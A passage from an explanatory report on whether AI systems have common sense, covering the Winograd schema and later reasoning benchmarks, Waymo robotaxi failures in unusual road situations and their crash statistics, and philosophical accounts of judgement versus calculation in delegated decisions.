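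Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed in 2011 to use such pairs as a test of understanding. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that the organisers picked one sentence from each pair at random and asked what the pronoun referred to. Because the right answer depended on a single word, a trick such as always choosing the most recent noun would succeed only half the time. The schemas drew on many kinds of knowledge. In one, a sack of potatoes lies above or below a bag of flour and "it had to be moved first". In another, Alice frantically tries to stop her daughter from chatting or barking at a party, and the reader must work out which of them is behaving strangely.

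At a competition in 2016, no system did much better than chance. In 2018, systems built on the language model BERT did no better than guessing on a version of the task. A group led by Vid Kocijan scored 72.5 per cent in May 2019, and by November another group had scored 90.1 per cent. The successful programs were large language models trained further on problems of this type.

Several of the test's creators helped write a review of its defeat, in which they said that solving it was no substitute for common sense. They had wrongly assumed that any system able to use the varied knowledge the test required would have much more of it and be able to acquire more. They had also banned sentence pairs that a program could solve by noticing which words often occur together, such as "racecar" and "fast", but it was never clear how to check for this or which body of text to use.

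In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to one of them, Ernest Davis, predicting that engineers would find ultra-clever techniques for this one task "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". The objection therefore predates their loss, though it may look as if they moved the goalposts afterwards. Others suggested in 2013 that systems should have to explain their choices. Today that requirement would probably do little to distinguish systems that understand from those that don't, since language models readily produce plausible explanations.

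### Tests of everyday reasoning in 2025 and 2026

*Watson & Holmes* (2026) lists some of the best-known common-sense tests. PIQA covers everyday actions and objects, and Social IQa covers social situations. CommonsenseQA has about 12,000 questions on things that are obvious to people, and HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. The best models now come close to human scores on most such tests, but the scores are hard to interpret. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a re-examination of HellaSwag in which researchers replaced the passages with irrelevant text. Models could often still select the same answer, which they must have done by using clues in the endings.

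SimpleBench is harder to solve in this way. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the test has 213 questions about space, time, social cues and verbal tricks, each with six possible answers, and every model attempts the whole set five times. Nine non-specialists averaged 83.7 per cent, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7 per cent in the first round of testing. In November 2025 the SimpleBench leaderboard had Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, at 56.7. By June 2026 the top score was 81.9 per cent, from Anthropic's Claude Fable. *SimpleBench* (2026), by the browser company Tabbit, relays a leaderboard of 8 September with Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 per cent and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6, but marks these figures as unverified.

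These results don't establish that machines have overtaken people. The human average comes from only 225 answers, 25 from each of nine participants. Even if the nine were typical, chance alone could move that average by about five percentage points either way, so scores of 81.9 and 86.6 are both compatible with a tie. Still, the gap has shrunk from 42 points to almost nothing in about two years.

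*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 questions, in 20 categories, that people should find trivially easy. In one, someone has to return a rental car to an agency across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to get there. The company Opper AI had earlier asked 53 models a similar question, about a nearby car wash, and most recommended walking. On BrainBench in March 2026, the best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3 per cent, GPT-5.4 scored 70.7, and the older GPT-4o scored 39.7.

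Tang doubts that models lack the necessary knowledge. They have the information that a car must be at the car wash to be washed, but fail to apply it because walking is the right answer to most questions about short distances. This resembles the problem Dreyfus described. BrainBench has no formal human baseline, however. Tang also chose its categories by collecting mistakes that models were already known to make, so the results show that the failures exist but not how common they are in ordinary use.

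More reasoning does not always correct failures of common sense. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) gave seven openly available models 200 inference problems, some on which textbook logic and ordinary speakers agree and others on which they disagree. For example, if a manager says that an employee may work on Monday or Tuesday, the employee will conclude that she may work on Monday. Standard logic does not allow that inference, though it does allow the one from "you must tell the truth" to "you must tell the truth or lie", which sounds absurd. The four models trained specifically to reason were nearly perfect on problems where logic and ordinary speakers agree, but did much worse where the two disagree. On those problems, some ordinary models that wrote out their steps did better. Telling the reasoning models to use everyday standards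 helped only partly.

McCarthy hoped to get common sense from formal logic, so it is striking that a strong habit of using formal logic can interfere with common sense. But people with expertise in logic chose the 200 problems and labelled the "everyday" answers, and the study didn't include the strongest commercial models.

### Unfamiliar games

A test of everyday knowledge can't show how a system copes with something entirely new, which is closer to an unspecified case. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes tests for AI, built ARC-AGI-3 to measure this. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, identify the goal and plan a way to reach it. About 500 members of the public tried the games before launch, and people can solve all of them. Scores depend on whether the player succeeds and how many actions the player needs.

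In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. With this harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations, raised the best score to 99.9 per cent. With it, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels.

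TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against a widely circulated comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued that Sol's low scores owed a lot to the set-up. The improvement is large either way, and the claim that AI systems can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar game no longer holds. But in July, two months earlier, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had reported that AI seemed to struggle to learn from experience in a complex board game, so success may not carry over to every kind of game.

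ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It describes the test as having "a tightly bounded scope", with fixed mechanics and definite goals. The games require only elementary concepts and no knowledge of hospitals, employers or the police. A player also learns by trying things, but a driver in a traffic break can't try the gap on the right a few times to see what the officers do, and a manager can't dismiss the handler as an experiment.

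### The long tail

Most road scenes belong to a few familiar kinds. The rest belong to thousands of kinds that are each rare, such as a traffic break or a row of rubbish bins around a burst water main. Engineers call these rare kinds the *long tail*.

If each car in a fleet of 3,000 driverless taxis makes 20 trips a day, and each trip includes one scene that the car could seriously misread, the fleet meets 60,000 such scenes a day. Cars that are right 99.9 per cent of the time would misread 60 of them a day, or about 22,000 a year. An equally reliable private driver who made two trips a day would misread one scene in about 16 months, and people who knew her would probably consider her a good driver.

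The average also hides where the mistakes happen. Suppose that one scene in a hundred is odd:

| Scenes | Number a day | Read correctly | Mistakes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59,400 | 99.99% | 6 |
| Odd | 600 | 91% | 54 |
| All | 60,000 | 99.9% | 60 |

Nine out of ten mistakes come from the odd scenes, and these are of many kinds, so engineers can't concentrate on just one. Suppose a particular kind turns up once in a million scenes. The fleet will meet it about every 17 days, so a perfect fix would prevent at most one mistake in that time, while the cars made about 1,000 others. Common sense would help because it applies to kinds of scene that nobody has listed. The fleet does have an advantage, though, because it can learn from a scene that a private driver would meet less than once in a thousand years.

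Tests reveal little about failures this rare. A developer who wants to be 95 per cent confident that a system errs less than once in 1,000 scenes needs about 3,000 representative scenes in a row without a mistake. One success on a given question may not mean much either. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 80.3 per cent on BrainBench, but only 74 per cent of the questions got a correct answer on every run. (Tang describes ten runs per question, although the reported total of 300 answers per model implies three.)

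The same arithmetic applies in an office. A program that scores 50 handlers every month and is right 99.9 per cent of the time will make about one mistake every 20 months, and the manager may never notice it. If a vendor sells the program to 2,000 such offices, it will make about 1,200 mistakes a year across them.

### No common sense, so no delegation?

These difficulties suggest a simple argument against handing over decisions:

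1. A decision-maker needs common sense to handle unclear cases well.
2. Current AI systems lack common sense.
3. Driving and dismissing employees both involve unclear cases that nobody can remove in advance.
4. Nobody should delegate a decision to a system that handles some of the cases badly.
5. So nobody should delegate driving or dismissals to current AI systems.

People who care only about performance reject premise 1. They say that if a car reads scenes correctly, it doesn't matter whether it understands them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that Fodor's and Dreyfus's objections don't apply to engineers who only want useful programs. OpenAI appeals to performance when it tells users that they can delegate tasks to Astra "with greater confidence", though a company is not a neutral judge of its own product.

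Hofstadter, Dreyfus and the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who distinguishes reckoning from judgement, take the other side. They think a system can produce right answers without understanding the question. This matters in practice because a technique that happens to work on familiar cases may fail without warning on a new one.

The two sides therefore disagree partly about how well a good record predicts what a system will do next, and evidence can help resolve that. Dennett suggested that people judge an agent's intelligence by what it would have done if the facts had been different. Someone who makes a sandwich intelligently would have stopped if she had learned that the turkey was poisoned. An employer can test a program in the same way. Its recommendation should change if the note in the handler's file says "on holiday without permission" instead of "son in hospital", but not if the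 note only gives her son a different name. The Winograd pairs used this method, and HellaSwag failed a version of it. If a system passed many such tests on cases its developers had never seen, the defenders of premise 1 would have much less evidence for their view.

Premise 2 groups very different systems together. The scoring formula has no common sense. The best language models have a great deal of everyday knowledge and usually apply it, but not reliably. In early 2026 one could still cite SimpleBench as evidence that ordinary people were clearly ahead of these models, but by September that claim was no longer safe. Such tests also include all the necessary facts in the question, whereas the hospital may be missing from the handler's file.

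Premise 3 looks sound, and neither the handler's case nor the traffic break comes marked as unclear. A company could weaken the premise by building a system that recognised unclear cases and passed them to a person, but recognising them partly depends on common sense.

Premise 4 is too strict, since it would also disqualify every human driver and manager. An AI system should be compared with whoever would otherwise decide. Sixty misread scenes a day may be an improvement if human drivers would have misread 120, provided the machine's mistakes are no more serious. Software mistakes can spread further, though. A program sold to 2,000 offices will repeat the same mistake in all of them until somebody discovers and fixes it, whereas the managers of those offices would make different mistakes.

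A more defensible premise is that people should delegate a decision to a system only if it does at least as well as the person it replaces, in unclear cases as well as ordinary ones, or if someone can catch its mistakes before they do harm. A firm could meet that condition if its program lists handlers with low output and the manager looks into each name herself. If the program instead sent a handler a dismissal letter automatically, the firm would need good evidence about how it treats people in that handler's position.

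## How driverless cars handle situations their rules do not cover

Driverless taxis already handle unclear situations with nobody in the front seat, and regulators require their operators to report crashes. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo provides over half a million trips a week. By its own figures, its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers would over the same distance. But in little more than a year, they drove past stopped school buses, held up an ambulance and entered freeway lanes that road crews had closed.

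### A dark junction, step by step

Suppose a power cut has put out the traffic lights at a busy junction, and a robotaxi arrives just before sunset. Someone in a dark jacket is standing in the middle of the road with one arm raised.

1. *Detection.* Cameras and other sensors pick up the signal housings, the waiting cars and the figure in the road. None of the lamps appears to be lit.
2. *Classification.* The software has to settle whether the lights have failed or the low sun has washed them out. It also has to settle whether the figure is a pedestrian waving to a friend or a police officer directing traffic.
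3. *Prediction.* A pedestrian will probably walk on to the kerb. An officer will stay where she is, and the other cars will move when she tells them to.
4. *Planning.* Waymo's software treats dark lights as a four-way stop, where every car halts and the drivers take turns. An officer's signal overrides that rule, so the right plan depends on how the software classified the figure.
5. *Remote assistance.* If the software rates its own reading as too doubtful, it can send a short question to a distant agent.
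6. *Fallback stop.* If the car can't safely continue, it has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, for instance by pulling over.

Engineers include the last two steps partly to catch what the first four miss, but neither is reliable. If the software has labelled the officer a pedestrian with high confidence, it will not send the agent a question, and it is hard to build a system that detects its own doubtful cases. The agent may also answer late or wrongly. A fallback stop helps only if the car can complete it without causing harm.

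Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had the best-known failure of this last kind. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and then stopped. The software misread the impact as a blow to the side of the car and pulled over to clear the lane, dragging the woman about 20 feet. Pulling over is right after a minor scrape, but a driver who had just hit a person would want to know where she was before moving the car. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

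### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut off power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Waymo had prepared for dark traffic lights, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Sometimes, though, the software asked a remote agent for confirmation first. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

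The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gave the city's account of the blackout after a public hearing in March 2026. More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Robotaxis delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

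An example shows how a sensible precaution can have this effect. The numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it has relative to the size of its fleet. Suppose 20 operators can each answer two questions a minute, or 40 in total. On a normal day the cars send 20 questions a minute and get answers almost at once. If a blackout raises the rate to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After an hour, 1,200 questions are waiting, and a new one takes half an hour to reach an operator.

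Remote assistance therefore works best when cars run into difficulty at different times and for different reasons, whereas a blackout causes the same difficulty for all of them at once. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the outage. Human drivers also struggled at the dark junctions, but they did not have to wait for an agent's permission to cross.

Waymo's remedy was to give the software information about regional outages so that its cars would cross dark junctions "more decisively". The software will decide more of these cases alone, which should shorten the queue but also removes a human check at junctions where the software was uncertain. The 7,000 crossings are some reassurance, although Waymo doesn't say how many an agent had confirmed.

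City officials also complained that Waymo was slow to respond to them, once taking almost an hour. State rules adopted in April 2026 require robotaxi companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The rules also let emergency officials order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes.

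### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for such a bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo explained why in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

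The company had programmed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do next. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way. Waiting for a school bus and keeping out of its way are both sensible instructions. A human driver would not have noticed any conflict between them, because a bus that has just put out its stop arms to let children on board is not about to move.

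Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Tekedra Mawakana, one of Waymo's two chief executives, called a school bus incident that September an "edge case". A stopped school bus is an ordinary sight to most Americans. A scene that is routine for people can evidently still be an edge case for software, because that depends on how the software's instructions and predictions combine.

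Waymo sent corrected software to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December. The recall was a formal notice of a safety defect and did not send cars back to a dealer, because Waymo owns them and can update them itself. The company knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault, but no collisions. Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passings by late November and wanted Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would do so. According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, district officials said that at least five passings happened after the update.

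The incident of 12 January 2026, when a remote agent wrongly answered "No" to a question about a bus's signals, also came after the update. The software had correctly stopped the car and asked the right question. According to the NTSB, the robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Four human drivers then passed the bus before the robotaxi moved, and a fifth did so after it. The incident shows that a human check can turn a correct decision into a wrong one, and it doesn't show that people reliably handle this situation better than the software.

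On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 fix had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that, according to the regulator, most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The rate of incidents could still have fallen, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while almost a year passed between the fix and the inquiry. But the later incidents show that removing one cause did not solve the problem. There may also have been more incidents than the known cases. When NHTSA began its first investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the regulator thought it very likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

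### Closed freeway lanes

In November 2025, Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, had told reporters before the launch that freeway driving was "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Road closures have been one of the main difficulties since then.

The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) describes a Waymo car returning to its depot one night in April 2024. Its only other route was the freeway, which Waymo's cars could not then use without a human driver, so it pulled over in a coned-off area. Five more Waymo cars and some human drivers followed it in.

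In April 2026, six robotaxis in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven more in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another Waymo filing with NHTSA, attributes the incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better recognition alone would not correct the second fault, because a system might identify a row of cones perfectly and still treat driving between them as less dangerous than the alternative.

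Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, said his car ran into difficulty as lanes merged ahead. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, he described construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and said the car "sped up".

Waymo took its cars off freeways, recalled 3,871 of them and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one.

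The incidents resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo told NHTSA of eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury.

The traffic break in San Francisco took place on 6 November, when highway patrol officers slowed traffic on Interstate 280 so that debris could be removed. According to Rivers, the robotaxi briefly drove onto the shoulder as it tried to overtake. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* adds that several officers used their cruisers to block it, and it then stayed back with the other traffic. The car had not responded appropriately to the cruisers' weaving alone, but it could evidently respond to a cruiser directly in its path.

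In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan remembers being confused by his first traffic break after he moved to California, but he still slowed down and stayed behind the police. He argues that driving is social behaviour as well as a matter of rules, since drivers wave one another through and work out whose turn it is when traffic lights fail. He expects companies will have to solve such situations as they come up, one recall at a time.

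On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The company then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering its fleet of 4,488 cars. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy for the freeway problem.

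Accounts of the November incidents give different dates. The DMV referred to three robotaxis that entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, said this happened on 5 November, the day before the traffic break, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Rivers writes that the recall mentions three incidents on 9 November. Both dates can be right if the Burlingame cars are among the eight incidents up to 6 November and the later three were separate. But since both accounts involve three incidents or cars, they may describe the same event, with one date wrong. For Route 101, 5 November is better supported because a named official gave that date for that specific incident.

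Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in a Vietnamese newspaper, reports that on 6 November Waymo had already restricted where its cars could drive, to keep them away from closed lanes. If three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, that restriction failed within days. The DMV also noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May.

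Fixing one situation at a time might fall short. The update in June dealt with construction zones, but road crews and police can close a lane with cones, a parked truck or a pair of moving cruisers, and so can flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault that led Waymo's cars on faster roads to slow down for a flooded lane without always stopping. These scenes look very different, and engineers may have to train or program the software for each. A person easily connects them because in each case she should stay out for the same reason, that the road ahead isn't safe or somebody is keeping it clear.

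Keeping the cars off freeways requires no such understanding. A Level 4 system only has to drive under the conditions its developer specifies, so Waymo can deal with certain scenes by withdrawing its cars from the roads where those scenes are most dangerous. This protects the public, but it is not evidence that the software has become better at interpreting those scenes.

### An officer hidden by traffic

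The other recall in November concerned junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash that led to it, on 8 May 2026. A robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing cars then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction looked clear, the robotaxi moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

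The software had read the officer's signal correctly. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that the system did not adequately retain an instruction while the person who gave it was temporarily out of sight. Waymo has linked no other collision to the fault. It started sending out an update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November.

People take for granted that a police officer's instruction to stop still applies when the officer disappears behind a bus. It would be easy to program a car to wait until the same officer waves it on, but the car might wait forever, because the officer may go home, a colleague may take over, or the traffic lights may come back on. A human driver notices whether other cars have started to move and whether anyone is still directing them. As in Fuller's example of the truck in the park, the driver has to consider the instruction's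 purpose, and the instruction ends when it no longer serves that purpose.

### Waymo's safety figures

There is also a large body of crash data to weigh against these failures. Waymo compares human drivers' record with its own over the 271.3 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The rates in the table are crashes per million miles.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
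|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that NHTSA requires. It calculates the human benchmark by dividing the number of police-reported passenger-vehicle crashes in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways, by the miles people drove there. It then adjusts this rate to reflect the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, since some districts have far more crashes than others. It also raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, because NHTSA estimates that about 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to police, but it does not make this correction for serious injuries.

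The 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes rests on the fewest events. Waymo reports 55 fewer than the benchmark predicts, which implies about three instead of 58. With so few, chance could easily make the count one or eight, so the true reduction might be anywhere between about 85 and 99 per cent. Chance has less effect on the figure for all injuries, which is based on roughly 180 crashes where the benchmark predicts about 1,020. That figure also doesn't depend much on the correction for unreported crashes. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be nearly three-quarters lower.

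The advantage varies with the kind of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against an expected 404, and seven with pedestrians against an expected 93. They had 88 rear-end crashes against an expected 169, a reduction of only about half. In some of these, a human driver presumably ran into the back of a robotaxi, which no robotaxi can entirely prevent.

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it uses public crash reports and lists the ones it counted, so others can repeat the calculation. On Waymo's page, David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by insurers, praises this openness. Waymo concedes that present data do not allow a perfect comparison between its cars and human drivers.

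Some critics object more to Waymo's rapid growth than to its crash statistics. Dave Cortese, a California state senator, said shortly before the freeway launch in 2025 that the company was taking "a tremendous risk" by expanding quickly with as little local control as possible. The statistics can't settle that dispute, because the benchmark doesn't cover human driving on freeways. They also count only crashes, so they leave out a robotaxi that holds up an ambulance or drives through a construction zone without hitting anything. A crash between two other cars that swerve to avoid a stalled robotaxi is left out too, because Waymo counts only crashes in which its own vehicle was part of the contact. The company defends this by pointing out that police data also omit vehicles that weren't touched.

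Comparisons with the average human driver are also difficult because that average includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers. A sober, attentive driver would come closer to Waymo's record. But the average is the right standard for judging whether robotaxis make a city's streets safer, because pedestrians encounter all of these drivers. A firm deciding whether to replace careful professional drivers would need a higher standard.

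The data are also too limited for a firm conclusion about deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, which would mean only about three over the distance Waymo had driven. A difference of one or two would mean little.

### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign on the opposite side of the road. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the SUV in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 miles per hour and braked, but its front right corner hit her. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

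According to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, Waymo said the car had slowed to less than six miles per hour by the time it reached her. An impact at six miles per hour carries about one-eighth of the energy of one at 17. Waymo also claimed that an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at a higher speed.

That is plausible as far as reaction time goes. At 17 miles per hour a car covers 25 feet every second, and even an alert person may take about a second to start braking. Software can respond much sooner and is not distracted by phones.

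The comparison is less informative about what should have happened before the girl appeared. "The same situation" presumably includes the same speed. The limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended only about 40 feet before it. It was half past eight on a school morning, and a child might have climbed out of the queue of cars alongside at any moment. A careful driver who noticed all this might have been doing 10 mph. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so at 10 mph it is about a third of what it is at 17. Many human drivers would have gone faster than the robotaxi, so the girl may have been lucky. But a model that starts when she steps out can compare only reflexes. It leaves out the choice of speed a few seconds earlier, which is where judgement would have shown. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations.

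### How a strong average and repeated failures can both be true

A driverless car can misread a scene and still brake for anyone who steps in front of it, because avoiding a collision and understanding a scene are different abilities. To avoid hitting a child, the software must calculate where she is, how fast she is moving and where she will be in a second's time. It can do this without working out why a bus has put out its stop arms. Waymo noted in the school bus recall that its collision-avoidance sensors and software continued to work while its cars drove past the buses. Most injury crashes on ordinary streets come from inattention, misjudged gaps and speeding, which software is much better than human drivers at avoiding.

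Unusual situations are also so rare that failures in them hardly affect the average. Waymo reported 24 incidents between April and November 2026 in which its cars entered closed freeway lanes, and schools in Austin and Atlanta documented 25 school bus violations, according to Claims Journal. None of these 49 incidents led to a reported collision. If one in ten had caused a serious injury, and all of those injuries had counted towards Waymo's total, the company would have had about eight serious crashes instead of three. The benchmark would still predict 58, so Waymo could still claim 86 per cent fewer. Yet five people would have been seriously injured because cars failed to respond correctly to a school bus or a row of cones, and few people would regard the average as an adequate answer.

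The calculation favours Waymo in some respects. There may be many undocumented incidents, the company's benchmark excludes freeways, and a car that hits a road crew at 65 miles per hour may kill several people. The calculation also doesn't account for how these failures cluster. Seven cars drove into closed lanes on the same day in May because they ran the same software. A fleet can go for months without a problem and then have a dozen in a week, so a good record over those months is less reassuring.

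A fair comparison would measure how often people and robotaxis go wrong in the same unusual situations. Waymo's figures don't do this, and the individual cases are mixed. Human drivers also went past the bus in Austin and followed a robotaxi onto a closed ramp in San Francisco, but none of the accounts of the traffic break mentions a human driver trying to get round the police. Before deciding on the school bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the recall filing doesn't give the rates.

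The question becomes more pressing as fleets grow. According to InsideEVs, Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, about four and a half times as many as in November 2026. If each car kept making mistakes at the same rate, the total number of mistakes would grow in proportion. The larger fleet would also gain more experience, but whether that makes up for the increase depends on how well a correction for one scene carries over to the next, and the record on closed lanes is discouraging so far.

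California took both sides of the evidence into account when it closed its freeways to Waymo's driverless cars but let them keep carrying passengers on surface streets, where their record is strongest. To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations". It can test its software repeatedly on the first two, but it is much harder to see how anyone could demonstrate competence in the third, which includes situations nobody has thought of yet.

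## Judgement compared with calculation in value-laden decisions

Regulators can compare a robotaxi company's crash count with that of human drivers, but they can't count an employer's mistaken dismissals in the same way, because people disagree about which ones were mistakes. Many writers conclude that such decisions need judgement, and that judgement is a different activity from calculation, so more calculating power would bring a machine no closer to it. The regress of rules doesn't establish this, since a thermostat also applies its rule without consulting another. Defending the claim requires a fuller account of what judgement is, and an answer to about seventy years of evidence that simple formulas often predict people's behaviour more accurately than experienced professionals do.

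### What judgement might add to calculation

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle described practical wisdom (*phronesis*) as the ability to deliberate well about what is good for human beings and to act accordingly. It concerns particular situations as well as general truths, so he thought young people, who lack experience, could excel at geometry but were seldom wise. He also separated practical wisdom from cleverness, which is skill at finding the means to any goal, good or bad. A clever manager could work out the cheapest lawful way to remove the claims handler who had a bad month while her son was in hospital, but a wise manager would also consider whether to remove her at all.

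Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, became interested in the subject through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. He was disturbed that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, a computation that somebody could eventually program, from choosing, which is the product of judgement and draws on emotion and the experience of living a human life. In these terms, the insurance office's program decides that the handler's score of 0.70 is below the threshold of 0.75, but somebody chose the threshold and chose to use it to determine whether people keep their jobs.

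The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew a similar distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He used *reckoning* for what computers do, present-day learning systems included, and *judgement* for deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation. Someone with judgement holds her own descriptions accountable to the world. If the handler's file lists six unexplained absences, a manager with judgement will remember that the file may be wrong about the woman it describes. A reckoning system processes the file without regard to whether it is right about her.

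Only Weizenbaum's account rules out judgement in any machine, however it behaves, because no machine will have lived a human life. A system could conceivably meet Aristotle's requirements by learning from a wide range of cases and pursuing good ends. Cantwell Smith thought that existing systems lacked judgement, but he did not think that every possible machine must lack it.

### Moor's empirical reply

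The American philosopher Moor (1979) argued in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* that people should investigate how well a computer makes a given kind of decision rather than settle the question in advance. He first rejected the idea that computers decide only in the way a tossed coin does. Arthur Samuel's draughts program looked several moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a weighted formula and adjusted the weights as it gained experience. It eventually beat a champion.

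Moor proposed two kinds of evidence for competence: a record of past decisions and the justifications offered for them. How much each matters depends on the standards that apply. Someone who regularly picks winning horses doesn't need to explain how, because each bet plainly succeeds or fails. But nobody can count how many of a professor's grades are "correct", so a critic has to examine the reasons for them. Moor thought computers could meet this kind of test too. MYCIN, a medical program with over 200 rules, recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain how it reached its advice. In an early evaluation, experts found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable.

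Weizenbaum conceded that computers might reach "correct" legal or psychiatric decisions, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He compared computers to outsiders in a foreign culture. Moor answered that the comparison confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. He argued that a foreign doctor may treat patients better than any local one, and that a computer that never catches an infection may know a great deal about curing one.

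The reply is more convincing for infections than for dismissals, because a drug's effect on bacteria doesn't depend on what people think is fair. Moor's second kind of evidence has also become harder to use. MYCIN's explanations listed the rules it had applied, but a language model can produce a persuasive justification that had little to do with how it reached its answer.

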